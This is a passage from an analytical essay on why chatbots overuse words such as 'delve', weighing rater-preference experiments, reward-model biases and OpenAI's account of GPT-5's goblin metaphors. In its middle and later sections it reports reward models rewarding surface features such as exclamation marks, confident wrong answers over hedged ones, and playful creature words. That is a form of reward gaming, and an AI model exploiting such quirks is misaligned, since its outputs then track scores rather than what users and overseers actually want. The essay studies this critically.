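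The overall result is weak evidence against the explanation because the experiment was too small to detect a slight preference. If raters truly chose marker words 52.4% of the time, as in the second experiment, a researcher would need about 3,400 independent ratings for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

Juzek and Ward suspect that participants marked down "delve" because they had learned to distrust it. The participants were probably young and interested in technology. Their ratings must have come after the publicity in April 2024, since the researchers drew the list of focal words from a copy of PubMed made that May. People who rated answers for ChatGPT in 2022 could not have learned the same distrust. The participants' dislike of "delve" is therefore weak evidence of what those earlier raters preferred, and no experiment run after the publicity can measure the earlier raters'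 preferences directly.

The result could have causes other than distrust. In one published pair, about spinal cord injuries, the focal-word version ends by claiming that the findings "surpass previous knowledge", and the plainer version makes no such boast. Juzek and Ward concede that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words was a poor method, because a word such as "surpasses" will spoil an abstract if it doesn't fit the content.

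The plainer versions also contained some chatbot vocabulary. The one about spinal cord injuries mentions a "crucial role", and "crucial" was one of the words that rose most in PubMed. Another published pair, from the half without "delve" in the first sentence, has a focal-word version that ends with "delving into the intricate mechanisms". So the word can appear in both halves, and sometimes only its position differs. Participants may have disliked "This study delves into" as an opening but not minded the word later on.

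### Thirty pairs without "delve"

In their second experiment, published in 2025, Juzek and Ward chose among abstracts that a model had written freely, instead of forcing words into texts. They reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords and had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write 500 abstracts from each set. They kept only those of 90 to 110 words and, because of the backlash against "delve", removed any that contained one of the 21 focal words. That left 8,710 of the 25,000.

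They scored these using their earlier list of words that the instruct model used more than the base model. If a word occurs *B* times per million words in the base model's output and *I* times in the instruct model's, its score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000:

score = (1/1000) × 100 × (*I* − *B*) / *B*.

An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Nuanced" scores 8.3 points, "firstly" 4.8, "revolutionize" 1.2 and "of" only 0.002. For each set of keywords, Juzek and Ward paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then used the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

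A single use of "nuanced" adds more to an abstract's score than the average total for high-scoring abstracts. One word could therefore determine whether an abstract entered the experiment, even though the base model had used that word only once or twice.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from parts of the Global South where English is an official or widely used language. Nine in ten lived in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. This sample matches the popular account of who trained ChatGPT better than it matches OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors, in which Zimbabwean was the only African nationality reported. Each participant compared 20 of the 30 pairs of abstracts and said which abstract in each pair they preferred overall.

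The researchers excluded 187 participants (46.8%), a rate they describe as in line with earlier studies. The remaining 213 people supplied 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair. They chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time and the low-scoring one 47.6%. If 97 of the choices for the high-scoring abstract had gone to the low-scoring one instead, the split would have been almost even.

### Whether 52.4% differs from chance

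Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, based on two calculations. A chi-square test gives a *p*-value below 0.01. A mixed model (a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs) estimates an intercept of 0.524 with a *z* of 33.2, which looks overwhelming.

That *z* is the intercept divided by its standard error, so it measures how far 0.524 is from zero, which is the wrong comparison. The intercept equals the share of choices that went to the high-scoring abstract, so the researchers must have coded those choices as 1 and the others as 0. (With a coding centred on zero, the intercept would have been far smaller.) A share of zero would mean that nobody ever chose a high-scoring abstract. The right comparison is with 0.5, the share expected if participants had no preference.

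The published figures are enough to make the right comparison. The standard error is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 0.0158, so

*z* = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5.

That gives a *p*-value of about 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 55.5%. The uncertainty may be greater, because the model's variance between participants is 0.104. If that figure measures how much their overall leanings differ, it alone would produce a standard error of 0.022.

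The chi-square test gives a stronger result because it wrongly treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. About 135 people judged each pair, so if one abstract is better written than its partner for reasons unrelated to its vocabulary, most of them will prefer it, and the test will count each preference as separate evidence about the words. The mixed model's estimates suggest that the preference typically varied by about 8 percentage points from pair to pair. With only 30 pairs, that variation alone makes the average uncertain by about 1.4 points, compared with a total effect of 2.4 points.

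The results therefore support the conclusion that participants preferred the high-scoring abstracts in these 30 pairs, but not that they would in another 30. More participants would hardly help. If the true preference is 52.4% and the pairs vary as much as these did, an experiment would need about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The pairs may also differ in other ways that affect the choice. Juzek and Ward mention sentence patterns such as "It's not about X, it's about Y", which could accompany the scored words, though they saw no clear sign of this when they read the pairs. They also acknowledge that topic words such as "radar" count towards the scores, but expect these only to add noise, which would make a real preference harder to find. Topic words could also exaggerate the preference, because participants might prefer an abstract that names the radar a study used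 simply for being more specific than one that leaves it out.

### The trouble with "nuanced"

If raters' preferences caused the overuse, people should most like the words whose frequency rose most in post-training. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, but participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% when it didn't. These two percentages average to 52.4% if about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word.

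Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants, as "delve" had, but say that confirming this would take more data. They hadn't planned to analyse the word separately. Their reading is plausible because people had already named "nuanced" online as a chatbot word. But it makes the rater-preference explanation hard to refute, since favouring a marker word counts as evidence that raters caused the overuse, while rejecting one counts as distrust that participants learned later. Post-training may also have increased the use of "nuanced" for some reason other than raters' choices.

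Researchers could test the distrust account by asking participants, after the ratings, which words they associate with chatbots. If the account is right, people who name "nuanced" should avoid it, and people who have never heard of the association should prefer it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. In that study, 69 people with expertise in machine learning rated research abstracts. They couldn't reliably tell which ones a chatbot had written, but their beliefs about who wrote each abstract affected how clear and credible they found it, generally in favour of those they thought were human-written.

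### Skimming, and the missing comparison group

The second experiment is a poor test of the idea that hurried raters use words as a sign of quality, because Juzek and Ward removed most of the people who hurried. Two items were attention checks, with an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button. The researchers dropped 158 participants who missed at least one. They dropped another 18 for repeatedly answering in less than 40% of the estimated reading time. That limit is about 15 seconds for a pair with 1,500 characters.

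Such exclusions are normal because random clicking adds only noise. But they also remove people who glance at both texts and choose on a general impression, and the quality-proxy argument is about those people. Nearly 40% of the participants failed the traps, despite pay of about $15 an hour, which suggests that skimming is common among paid raters. If skimmers rely on marker words, fast participants should prefer those words more strongly than slow participants do. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that for ethical and practical reasons they couldn't reproduce the working conditions of people who rate answers for a living.

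Neither experiment included participants from the United States or Britain, so even a firm result would not show whether the preference comes from raters' English, their age or the task. The first experiment used Indian participants and the second mostly African ones, but they judged different texts, so comparing the two doesn't show whether dialect matters. Juzek and Ward leave the question to future research. They have published all 30 pairs, so another team could show them to British and Nigerian participants of different ages and give half of each group a time limit.

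### British and expert readers

Other studies have found that people outside the Global South like chatbot prose. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote an alternative, which the participants could edit. They preferred the chatbot's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

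A separate group of 10,017 British readers rated the paragraphs on scales of 0 to 100 without knowing where they came from. They rated the chatbot-assisted ones 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They also thought the writers of those paragraphs were better educated and much more likely to be native English speakers. If these chatbots write in a Nigerian or Indian style, British readers evidently didn't recognise it as foreign.

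Raters may have preferred the chatbot's paragraphs for their content rather than their wording. A chatbot that starts from a few notes can add arguments, which make a paragraph more informative whatever words it uses. Ratings differed by an average of about 10 points when the chatbot worked only from bullet points, and about 5 when it rewrote the person's full paragraph. Röttger and colleagues didn't test individual words.

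Specialists judging scientific prose show a similar taste. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 researchers in language technology compared passages from papers with versions improved by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model whose abstracts used "delves" so often. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating favoured the chatbot's version by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. The differences were 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, and the difference for trustworthiness could be due to chance.

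Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the raters afterwards and found that they generally disliked chatbot writing. So people can say they dislike the style even when a group like theirs rates it highly in blind comparisons. This fits the idea that raters built up a habit in chatbots that users now complain about. But this was a pilot study with two ratings per pair. The prompts also often asked the chatbot for clearer text, and its revisions changed sentence structure and punctuation as well as vocabulary.

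The results from Akpinar and colleagues suggest that chatbot vocabulary alone doesn't impress readers. They compared human-written abstracts with versions edited by Llama 3.1 8B and with new abstracts that the model wrote from the full papers. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest and the new ones lowest, so they evidently preferred human content with a chatbot's edits. If marker words were enough to impress these readers, the new abstracts should have done well too.

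### Style as a sign of quality

Juzek and Ward support the quality-proxy argument with an experiment from Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023). GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in several ways, sometimes with deliberate factual or grammatical errors. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Then 377 American crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of the same pairs. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a higher number means more wins.

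| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd workers' ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short, correct one about 58% of the time and an ungrammatical but accurate one about 51% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that the ungrammatical answer would beat the long one about 78% of the time.

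These crowd workers were all in the United States, and the task made them wait 20 seconds before answering. Raters in poorer countries are therefore not the only ones who judge by appearance. This makes it more plausible that the task itself causes rater preference, and less necessary to explain that preference by dialect. But Wu and Aji varied length, grammar and accuracy, not vocabulary, and raters who are impressed by length may not be impressed by words such as "intricate".

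The closest test of vocabulary concerns jargon, and its result fits poorly with the quality-proxy argument. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from an open collection of preference data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. They then had GPT-4o write pairs of answers with the same content, one in technical language and one in plain words, and showed 100 such pairs to raters in the United States and Britain. The raters preferred the jargon in only 20.9% of the pairs.

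In the original data, raters probably preferred answers with jargon because those answers tended to be better informed, not because they liked the jargon. The same could be true of marker words. The comparison isn't exact, because "intricate" is much easier to understand than a phrase like "hemodynamic homeostasis". The artificial pairs also made the jargon unusually conspicuous, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out.

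### What real preference data show

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how general traits, such as formality and verbosity, relate to raters' preferences. They had a chatbot judge which answer in each pair had more of a trait, then compared its judgments with the raters' choices. On their scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means that raters always chose the answer with more of the trait. In MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 comparisons, formal language scored between 0.10 and 0.13 for human raters, so they chose the more formal answer at least 55% of the time when the two differed in formality. Verbosity scored between 0.30 and 0.37.

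If raters slightly prefer formal language, they would tend to favor answers containing words such as "underscore" and "delve" even if they don't care about the words themselves. Raters without expertise in the subject showed a slightly stronger preference for formality than experts did, as the quality-proxy argument predicts, but the difference is within the margin of error. Findeis and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Formal answers may also be longer, so part of the apparent preference for formality could be a preference for length.

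Raters' stated reasons are not much help in detecting such a slight preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used keywords to link 49.4% of raters' written justifications to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to length. A rater who chose an answer partly for its vocabulary might well describe it as coherent, or not know that the words had affected her.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses records of how annotators read to estimate which words they look at while choosing between answers. In one example, they focused on an odd remark about mayonnaise being "used as a weapon", in the answer they went on to prefer. The same method could test the rater-preference explanation more directly by showing whether hurried raters' eyes stop at words like "intricate" and whether they then choose the answer that contains them.

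None of these studies covers "delve", and none measures how raters respond to any other single marker word in real preference data. A researcher could measure this simply by collecting pairs in which only one answer contains the word, matching the answers for length and quality, and counting how often raters prefer the answer with the word. Matching matters, as Peng and colleagues found with the apparent preference for "not X, but Y".

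Finding enough pairs is difficult. If a word appears in one answer in a hundred and raters prefer it 52.4% of the time, a reliable test would need about 170,000 comparisons. MultiPref has 10,000. The Tülu 3 preference data have enough, with 272,000 pairs, but chatbots judged them, so the data would mainly show what chatbots prefer.

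## What the reward model adds of its own

A reward model can score "delve" highly even if no rater cared about the word, because the word may tend to appear in winning answers. The reward model also starts out as a language model with its own biases, and during reinforcement learning it scores answers unlike any that raters compared. Researchers have found signs of all three problems, though mostly in formatting, length or one-word answers. The clearest case involving a word in ordinary prose is ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which OpenAI traced in 2026 to a reward signal.

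### Shortcuts in the preference data

Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and "delve" appears in 2% of accurate answers and 1% of inaccurate ones, perhaps because the model that writes better answers also uses the word more. When only one answer in a pair contains "delve", that answer wins about two-thirds of the time. A reward model that can't check facts will predict the raters' choices best if it adds about 0.7 points for the word, which is the log odds of winning. A reward model that judged accuracy perfectly would predict no better with this bonus, so the bonus should be largest on subjects where the reward model judges accuracy poorly. DPO can learn the same preference for the word, because it trains on the same pairs.

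Bharadwaj and colleagues found shortcuts like this in real reward models. They measured how well surface features, including length, structure, vagueness and jargon, predicted which answer a reward model scored higher and which answer people chose. On average, the features correlated positively with the models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs written to differ only in jargon, though this result concerns technical language in general, not any particular word. Further training on pairs that broke the link between these features and quality reduced the disagreement by an average of 6.9%, which suggests that the original data were part of the cause.

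*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example involving format, with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour. One is short and correct. The other opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. This tiny gap is equivalent to predicting that 50.4% of raters would choose the wrong answer, but a developer using the model to label pairs for DPO would still record the wrong answer as the better one.

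The same study measured how often reward models picked the better answer in RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The table splits the results by which answer was longer and which had more exclamation marks.

| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer has more "!" | Better answer has fewer "!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
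| FsfairX (7B) | 95.1% | 77.9% | 90.8% | 71.1% |
| INF (70B) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 90.7% |

Exclamation marks are the closest thing to a marker word in this study, because a single symbol tells the reader nothing about an answer's accuracy. All three models did worse on pairs where the better answer had fewer of them, though those pairs may simply be harder. When Shinoda and colleagues suppressed the neurons that tracked exclamation marks and four other surface features, FsfairX improved only from 71.1% to 72.2% on those pairs, and GRM didn't improve at all. Either those neurons contribute little to the bias, or much of the gap has another cause.

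### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for favoured words directly in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They tested ten leading open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every possible one-token answer by its score. A reward model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens if it was built on Llama 3, or 256,000 if it was built on Google's Gemma.

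Most of the top answers are unsurprising, but a small Gemma-based model scored "sonder" at 4.22, above "wonder" (4.09) and "bliss" (3.92). Its highest scores went to "LOVE" and "felicity". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The word also scored well as an answer to what the worst thing ever is, alongside evasive answers such as "depends". A reward model with a lexical tic would behave in much the same way, giving a word a high score almost regardless of the question. Few raters can have compared answers containing "sonder", so they probably didn't teach the model to favour it.

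Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which counts against this explanation for "delve". The word is rare in ordinary text, so the pattern would lower its score. All ten models showed the pattern when the question was about the best thing ever, partly because pleasant words are common. Once the researchers allowed for that, it remained clear in only two models for the question about the best thing, but in eight for the question about the worst.

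Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick between two Wikipedia topics. The average rank correlation between models and people was 0.29, which means a model and people put a random pair of topics in the same order roughly 65% of the time. Two reward models did so roughly 78% of the time, so the models seem to share some leanings that people lack. They also have individual quirks, since one gave its top score to "Sports bra" and another to "Gödel, Escher, Bach". However, the website's visitors weren't the raters whose choices trained the models, so some of the disagreement may be between these two groups of people. The visitors also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

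These experiments cover single words only as complete answers. "Delve" would make no sense as an answer to any of the questions, and its score as an answer wouldn't show whether it raises the score of a paragraph that contains it.

### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data but scored answers about the greatest thing ever differently. The one built on Gemma ranked "love" near the top, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the difference came from the underlying language models.

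The study used psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and about relationships, such as "family" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did when the question was positive, and Gemma-based models ranked the relationship words higher. Even before preference training, the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

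The researchers then trained their own reward models from small instruct versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Because only the starting model varied, this is strong evidence that a reward model's word scores can depend on its starting model as well as its raters.

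It is harder to judge whether such leanings could have survived in OpenAI's early reward models. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, which would yield 200,000 pairs or more, although pairs from the same prompt overlap. That might be enough to correct a leaning towards words as common as "love". "Delve" would appear in far fewer comparisons, so the data would do less to correct any leaning towards it.

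The reward model could also have inherited some of the annotators' own vocabulary. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from a model fine-tuned on example answers. If those answers had made "delve" more likely in the fine-tuned model, the reward model could have favoured the word before raters had ranked anything. This remains a hypothesis, because Christian and colleagues studied words for values rather than stylistic words.

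### Model styles and dialects

Whole answers are a more realistic test than single words. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how predictable the text was to one language model, then subtracted the median for the other models in a panel of ten. A high result means the answer is written in something like that model's style. They compared the results with the scores five reward models gave the answers.

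The correlations averaged about 0.1, ignoring sign. For some combinations of reward model and language model they were between 0.2 and 0.4, accounting for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that reward models score answers higher or lower because their style is familiar. But some language models may simply write better answers, and even an unbiased reward model would then give higher scores to text that resembles theirs. Testing which explanation is right would require answers of equal quality in different styles. If the bias is real, it could push a new chatbot towards an older one's phrasing, including marker words, but the study measured the predictability of whole texts, not the effect of individual words.

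In another of their experiments, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. But the hedge changes how certain an answer sounds, whereas "delve" means almost the same as "explore", so a reward model could be very sensitive to hedging without preferring one synonym to another.

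A reward model might also favour a dialect that its raters didn't speak. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) collected tokens that appear only in the dialect versions of a set of texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others that appear only in the standard American versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Ten reward models scored each token as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average, and they scored higher for each of African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. However, the lists differ in more than dialect. "Calculate", for example, comes from the wording of maths problems and is a poor answer to the question in any variety of English.

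The pattern disappeared in longer texts. Elle gave the reward models reasoning problems in standard American or African American English, each followed by the same answer. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the standard version for problems about algorithms, 0.14 points higher with the African American version for planning problems, and almost the same for maths. Two reward models from one institute, one built on a base Llama model and the other on its instruct version, favoured opposite dialects. These results make a consistent dialect bias in reward models look unlikely. They are weak evidence about the annotator-dialect explanation, because the study didn't include Nigerian English and varied the dialect of the problem, whereas testing what a chatbot would learn to write requires varying the answer.

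### Answers that no rater has compared

During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's answers can become quite different from those in the preference data, and the scores become less reliable. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports on a small model, Qwen3-4B, that learned to write stories from a judge's scores against a rubric. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and some stories acquired stray non-English tokens, which apparently didn't lower the scores enough for training to remove them. A different training scheme, which compared stories in pairs, cut the repetition measure to 7.52. Training on a judge's scores can therefore make a model more or less repetitive, depending on how the scoring works. The judge in this study was a language model, not a reward model fitted to people's choices.

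A word can spread even if it doesn't raise the score. When an answer does well, reinforcement learning makes everything in it more likely, including parts that had nothing to do with its success. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sometimes produced a burst of random tokens while reasoning and then resumed its reasoning normally. Some of those attempts still earned a reward, and the developers found that this tended to reinforce the gibberish. Over enough examples, these effects should largely cancel out, because the same tokens also appear in failed attempts. They matter most for rare tokens, which appear in too few attempts for the average to be reliable.

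### How OpenAI traced the goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time.

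The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, usually in metaphors. This time, the staff found the mentions concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Its instructions told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

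The instructions alone could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more playful metaphors. But the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores each reward signal had given to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin and to answers that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

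Comparing answers to the same task controls for differences between tasks, but not for differences in tone. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness, so the tone may have earned the reward rather than the word "goblin". OpenAI's summary is that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. To show that the word itself earned the reward, the staff would have had to replace "goblin" with something equally playful and score the answer again. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was.

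### How the habit spread and how OpenAI tried to stop it

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked mentions of the word during training with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increase was probably much smaller without the instructions, because the word started out much rarer there.

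*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881.4%, or about fortyfold, under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% under the default one. If those numbers are right, the habit hadn't yet reached ordinary conversations with GPT-5.4, even though it was spreading in OpenAI's training samples. The samples and the conversations may have come from different models or used different instructions.

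OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the word "goblin" further. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain "goblin", so the model uses the word more often. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the word from them even without the Nerdy reward. Staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

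An experiment on smaller models suggests that the reuse of answers may have been important. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that mentioned goblins, each time under a different set of instructions. When the instructions were only "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under those instructions and 50.5% under others. When the instructions described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited to those instructions, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under the rest. The Nerdy instructions also described a playful mentor, so on this evidence its training alone might not have spread the word far, whereas putting goblins into general fine-tuning data would have. The comparison is loose because the experiment taught the habit through example answers, while OpenAI's began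 with a reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before its staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

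As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that the model should never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were unmistakably relevant. *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*, a page of links on the writer Gwern's website, records the wording. Users found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post of 28 April by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. He reasoned that companies keep such instructions as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without this one. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, along with a command for switching the instruction off.

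### What the goblin case leaves open

The case shows that a reward signal can make a chatbot overuse a rare word without any influence from annotators' dialect. Nobody has suggested that "goblin" is a common metaphor in Nigeria or the Philippines, and the pattern followed a particular reward. OpenAI could also inspect the scores, the training samples and the fine-tuning data, which no outside researcher has been able to do for a commercial chatbot. The main weakness is that these findings come only from OpenAI. The company also made several changes at about the same time, so a later fall in mentions of goblins wouldn't show which change had worked.

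Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates. A 175% rise could take "goblin" from one answer in a million to nearly three in a million, or from one in a thousand to nearly three in a thousand. She also notes that OpenAI doesn't say how much of the effect came from the Nerdy instructions, the reward, the fine-tuning data or users who had picked up the model's way of talking.

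OpenAI refers throughout to a "reward signal" but doesn't say what produced it. It could have come from a reward model trained on raters' choices, in which case the raters may have liked the goblins and the model may only have learned their taste. It could also have come from a chatbot grading answers against a description of the personality, with no rater involved. The case is therefore good evidence that rewards can cause a tic, but it doesn't show whether this one came from a reward model's error or from a preference that raters really had. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the signal favoured goblins over, say, wizards. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* suggests that goblin metaphors look playful, clever and nerdy, which is plausible but would be true of many other words.

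The goblin case is not direct evidence about "delve", which ChatGPT was overusing years earlier. "Delve" also turned up in ordinary answers and abstracts, where no special personality could explain it. But the audit would work just as well on an older model. If OpenAI has kept the reward model and preference data behind ChatGPT-3.5, it could use the reward model to score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they say "delve" or "explore", then compare the scores with the original raters' choices.

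## How a slight preference becomes heavy overuse

In Juzek and Ward's second experiment, participants chose the abstracts with more chatbot vocabulary 52.4% of the time, a very slight preference. Yet Llama's instruct version uses "underscore" 29 times as often as its base version. If raters' preferences caused that increase, preference tuning must be able to greatly amplify a slight preference. Two formulas show how this could happen.

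### From choices to scores, and from scores to words

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, the difference between the two answers' rewards is the log odds of that choice:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

An even split gives a difference of 0. A preference of 52.4% gives ln(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096.

The other formula describes how the scores change the chatbot's answers when developers also penalise it for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. To calculate the penalty, they divide each answer's new probability by its starting probability, take the logarithm, average the results over the answers the chatbot now gives, and multiply by a constant, *β*. The smaller *β* is, the further the chatbot can move from the starting model.

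At the best possible trade-off, an answer's reward minus *β* times that logarithm must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one of them, the chatbot could do better by giving that answer more often. Rearranging gives

new probability = starting probability × exp(*r* / *β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, take this result from the inventors of DPO, which aims at the same optimum as RLHF. The arithmetic therefore covers both methods.

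*Z* cancels when we compare two answers. Training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(reward difference / *β*), which equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1/*β*. If raters choose that answer 52.4% of the time, their odds are 1.10 to 1. At *β* = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, training then multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer by 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6.

| Raters' preference | Reward difference | Odds multiplied by, at *β* = 0.1 | At *β* = 0.05 |
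|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 55% | 0.201 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 58 | 3,325 |

For a rare word, multiplying the odds is nearly the same as multiplying the frequency. If the starting model writes the favoured version once in a hundred answers, multiplying the odds by 2.6 raises the rate to 2.6 in a hundred. If it already writes that version half the time, the same factor raises the rate only to 72%. Rare words can therefore show the largest percentage rises, and "delve" and "nuanced" both started out very rare.

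Nothing in the formula makes the bonus shrink as the word spreads, so the thousandth "delve" earns as much as the first.

### How strong a preference "nuanced" would need

The calculation also works backwards, from a word's overuse to the raters' preference for it. "Nuanced" is 84 times as common in the instruct version of Llama 3.2 as in the base version. The natural logarithm of 84 is 4.43, and multiplying it by a *β* of 0.1 gives a reward difference of 0.443. That corresponds to raters choosing the version with "nuanced" about 61% of the time. At *β* = 0.05, they would need to choose it only 55.5% of the time.

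The 84-fold figure is uncertain because it rests on one or two uses by the base model, but the required preference depends on the logarithm of the increase, so it changes little. With three uses instead of one, the increase would have been 28-fold and the required preference 58%. Even the most extreme case doesn't require a strong preference. If ChatGPT's starting model had used "delves" as rarely as PubMed abstracts did in 2020, reaching the rate in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts would have taken an increase of about 870-fold and, at *β* = 0.1, a preference of 66%.

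So the size of the overuse doesn't count against the rater-preference explanation. But a 61% preference should be easy to find, and participants in the experiment chose the abstracts that contained "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time. In the formula, with *β* = 0.1, that rate would cut the odds to about a quarter of their starting level. The original raters may still have liked the word, but no one has observed the 61% preference that the explanation requires.

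A fairer test would use a word whose use rose sharply after tuning and that has had no publicity. The two texts in each pair would have to differ only in that word. For an 80% chance of detecting a preference, the test would need about 160 independent ratings if the preference were 61%, and about 3,400 if it were 52.4%.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The result depends on three assumptions, and they don't all fail in the same direction.

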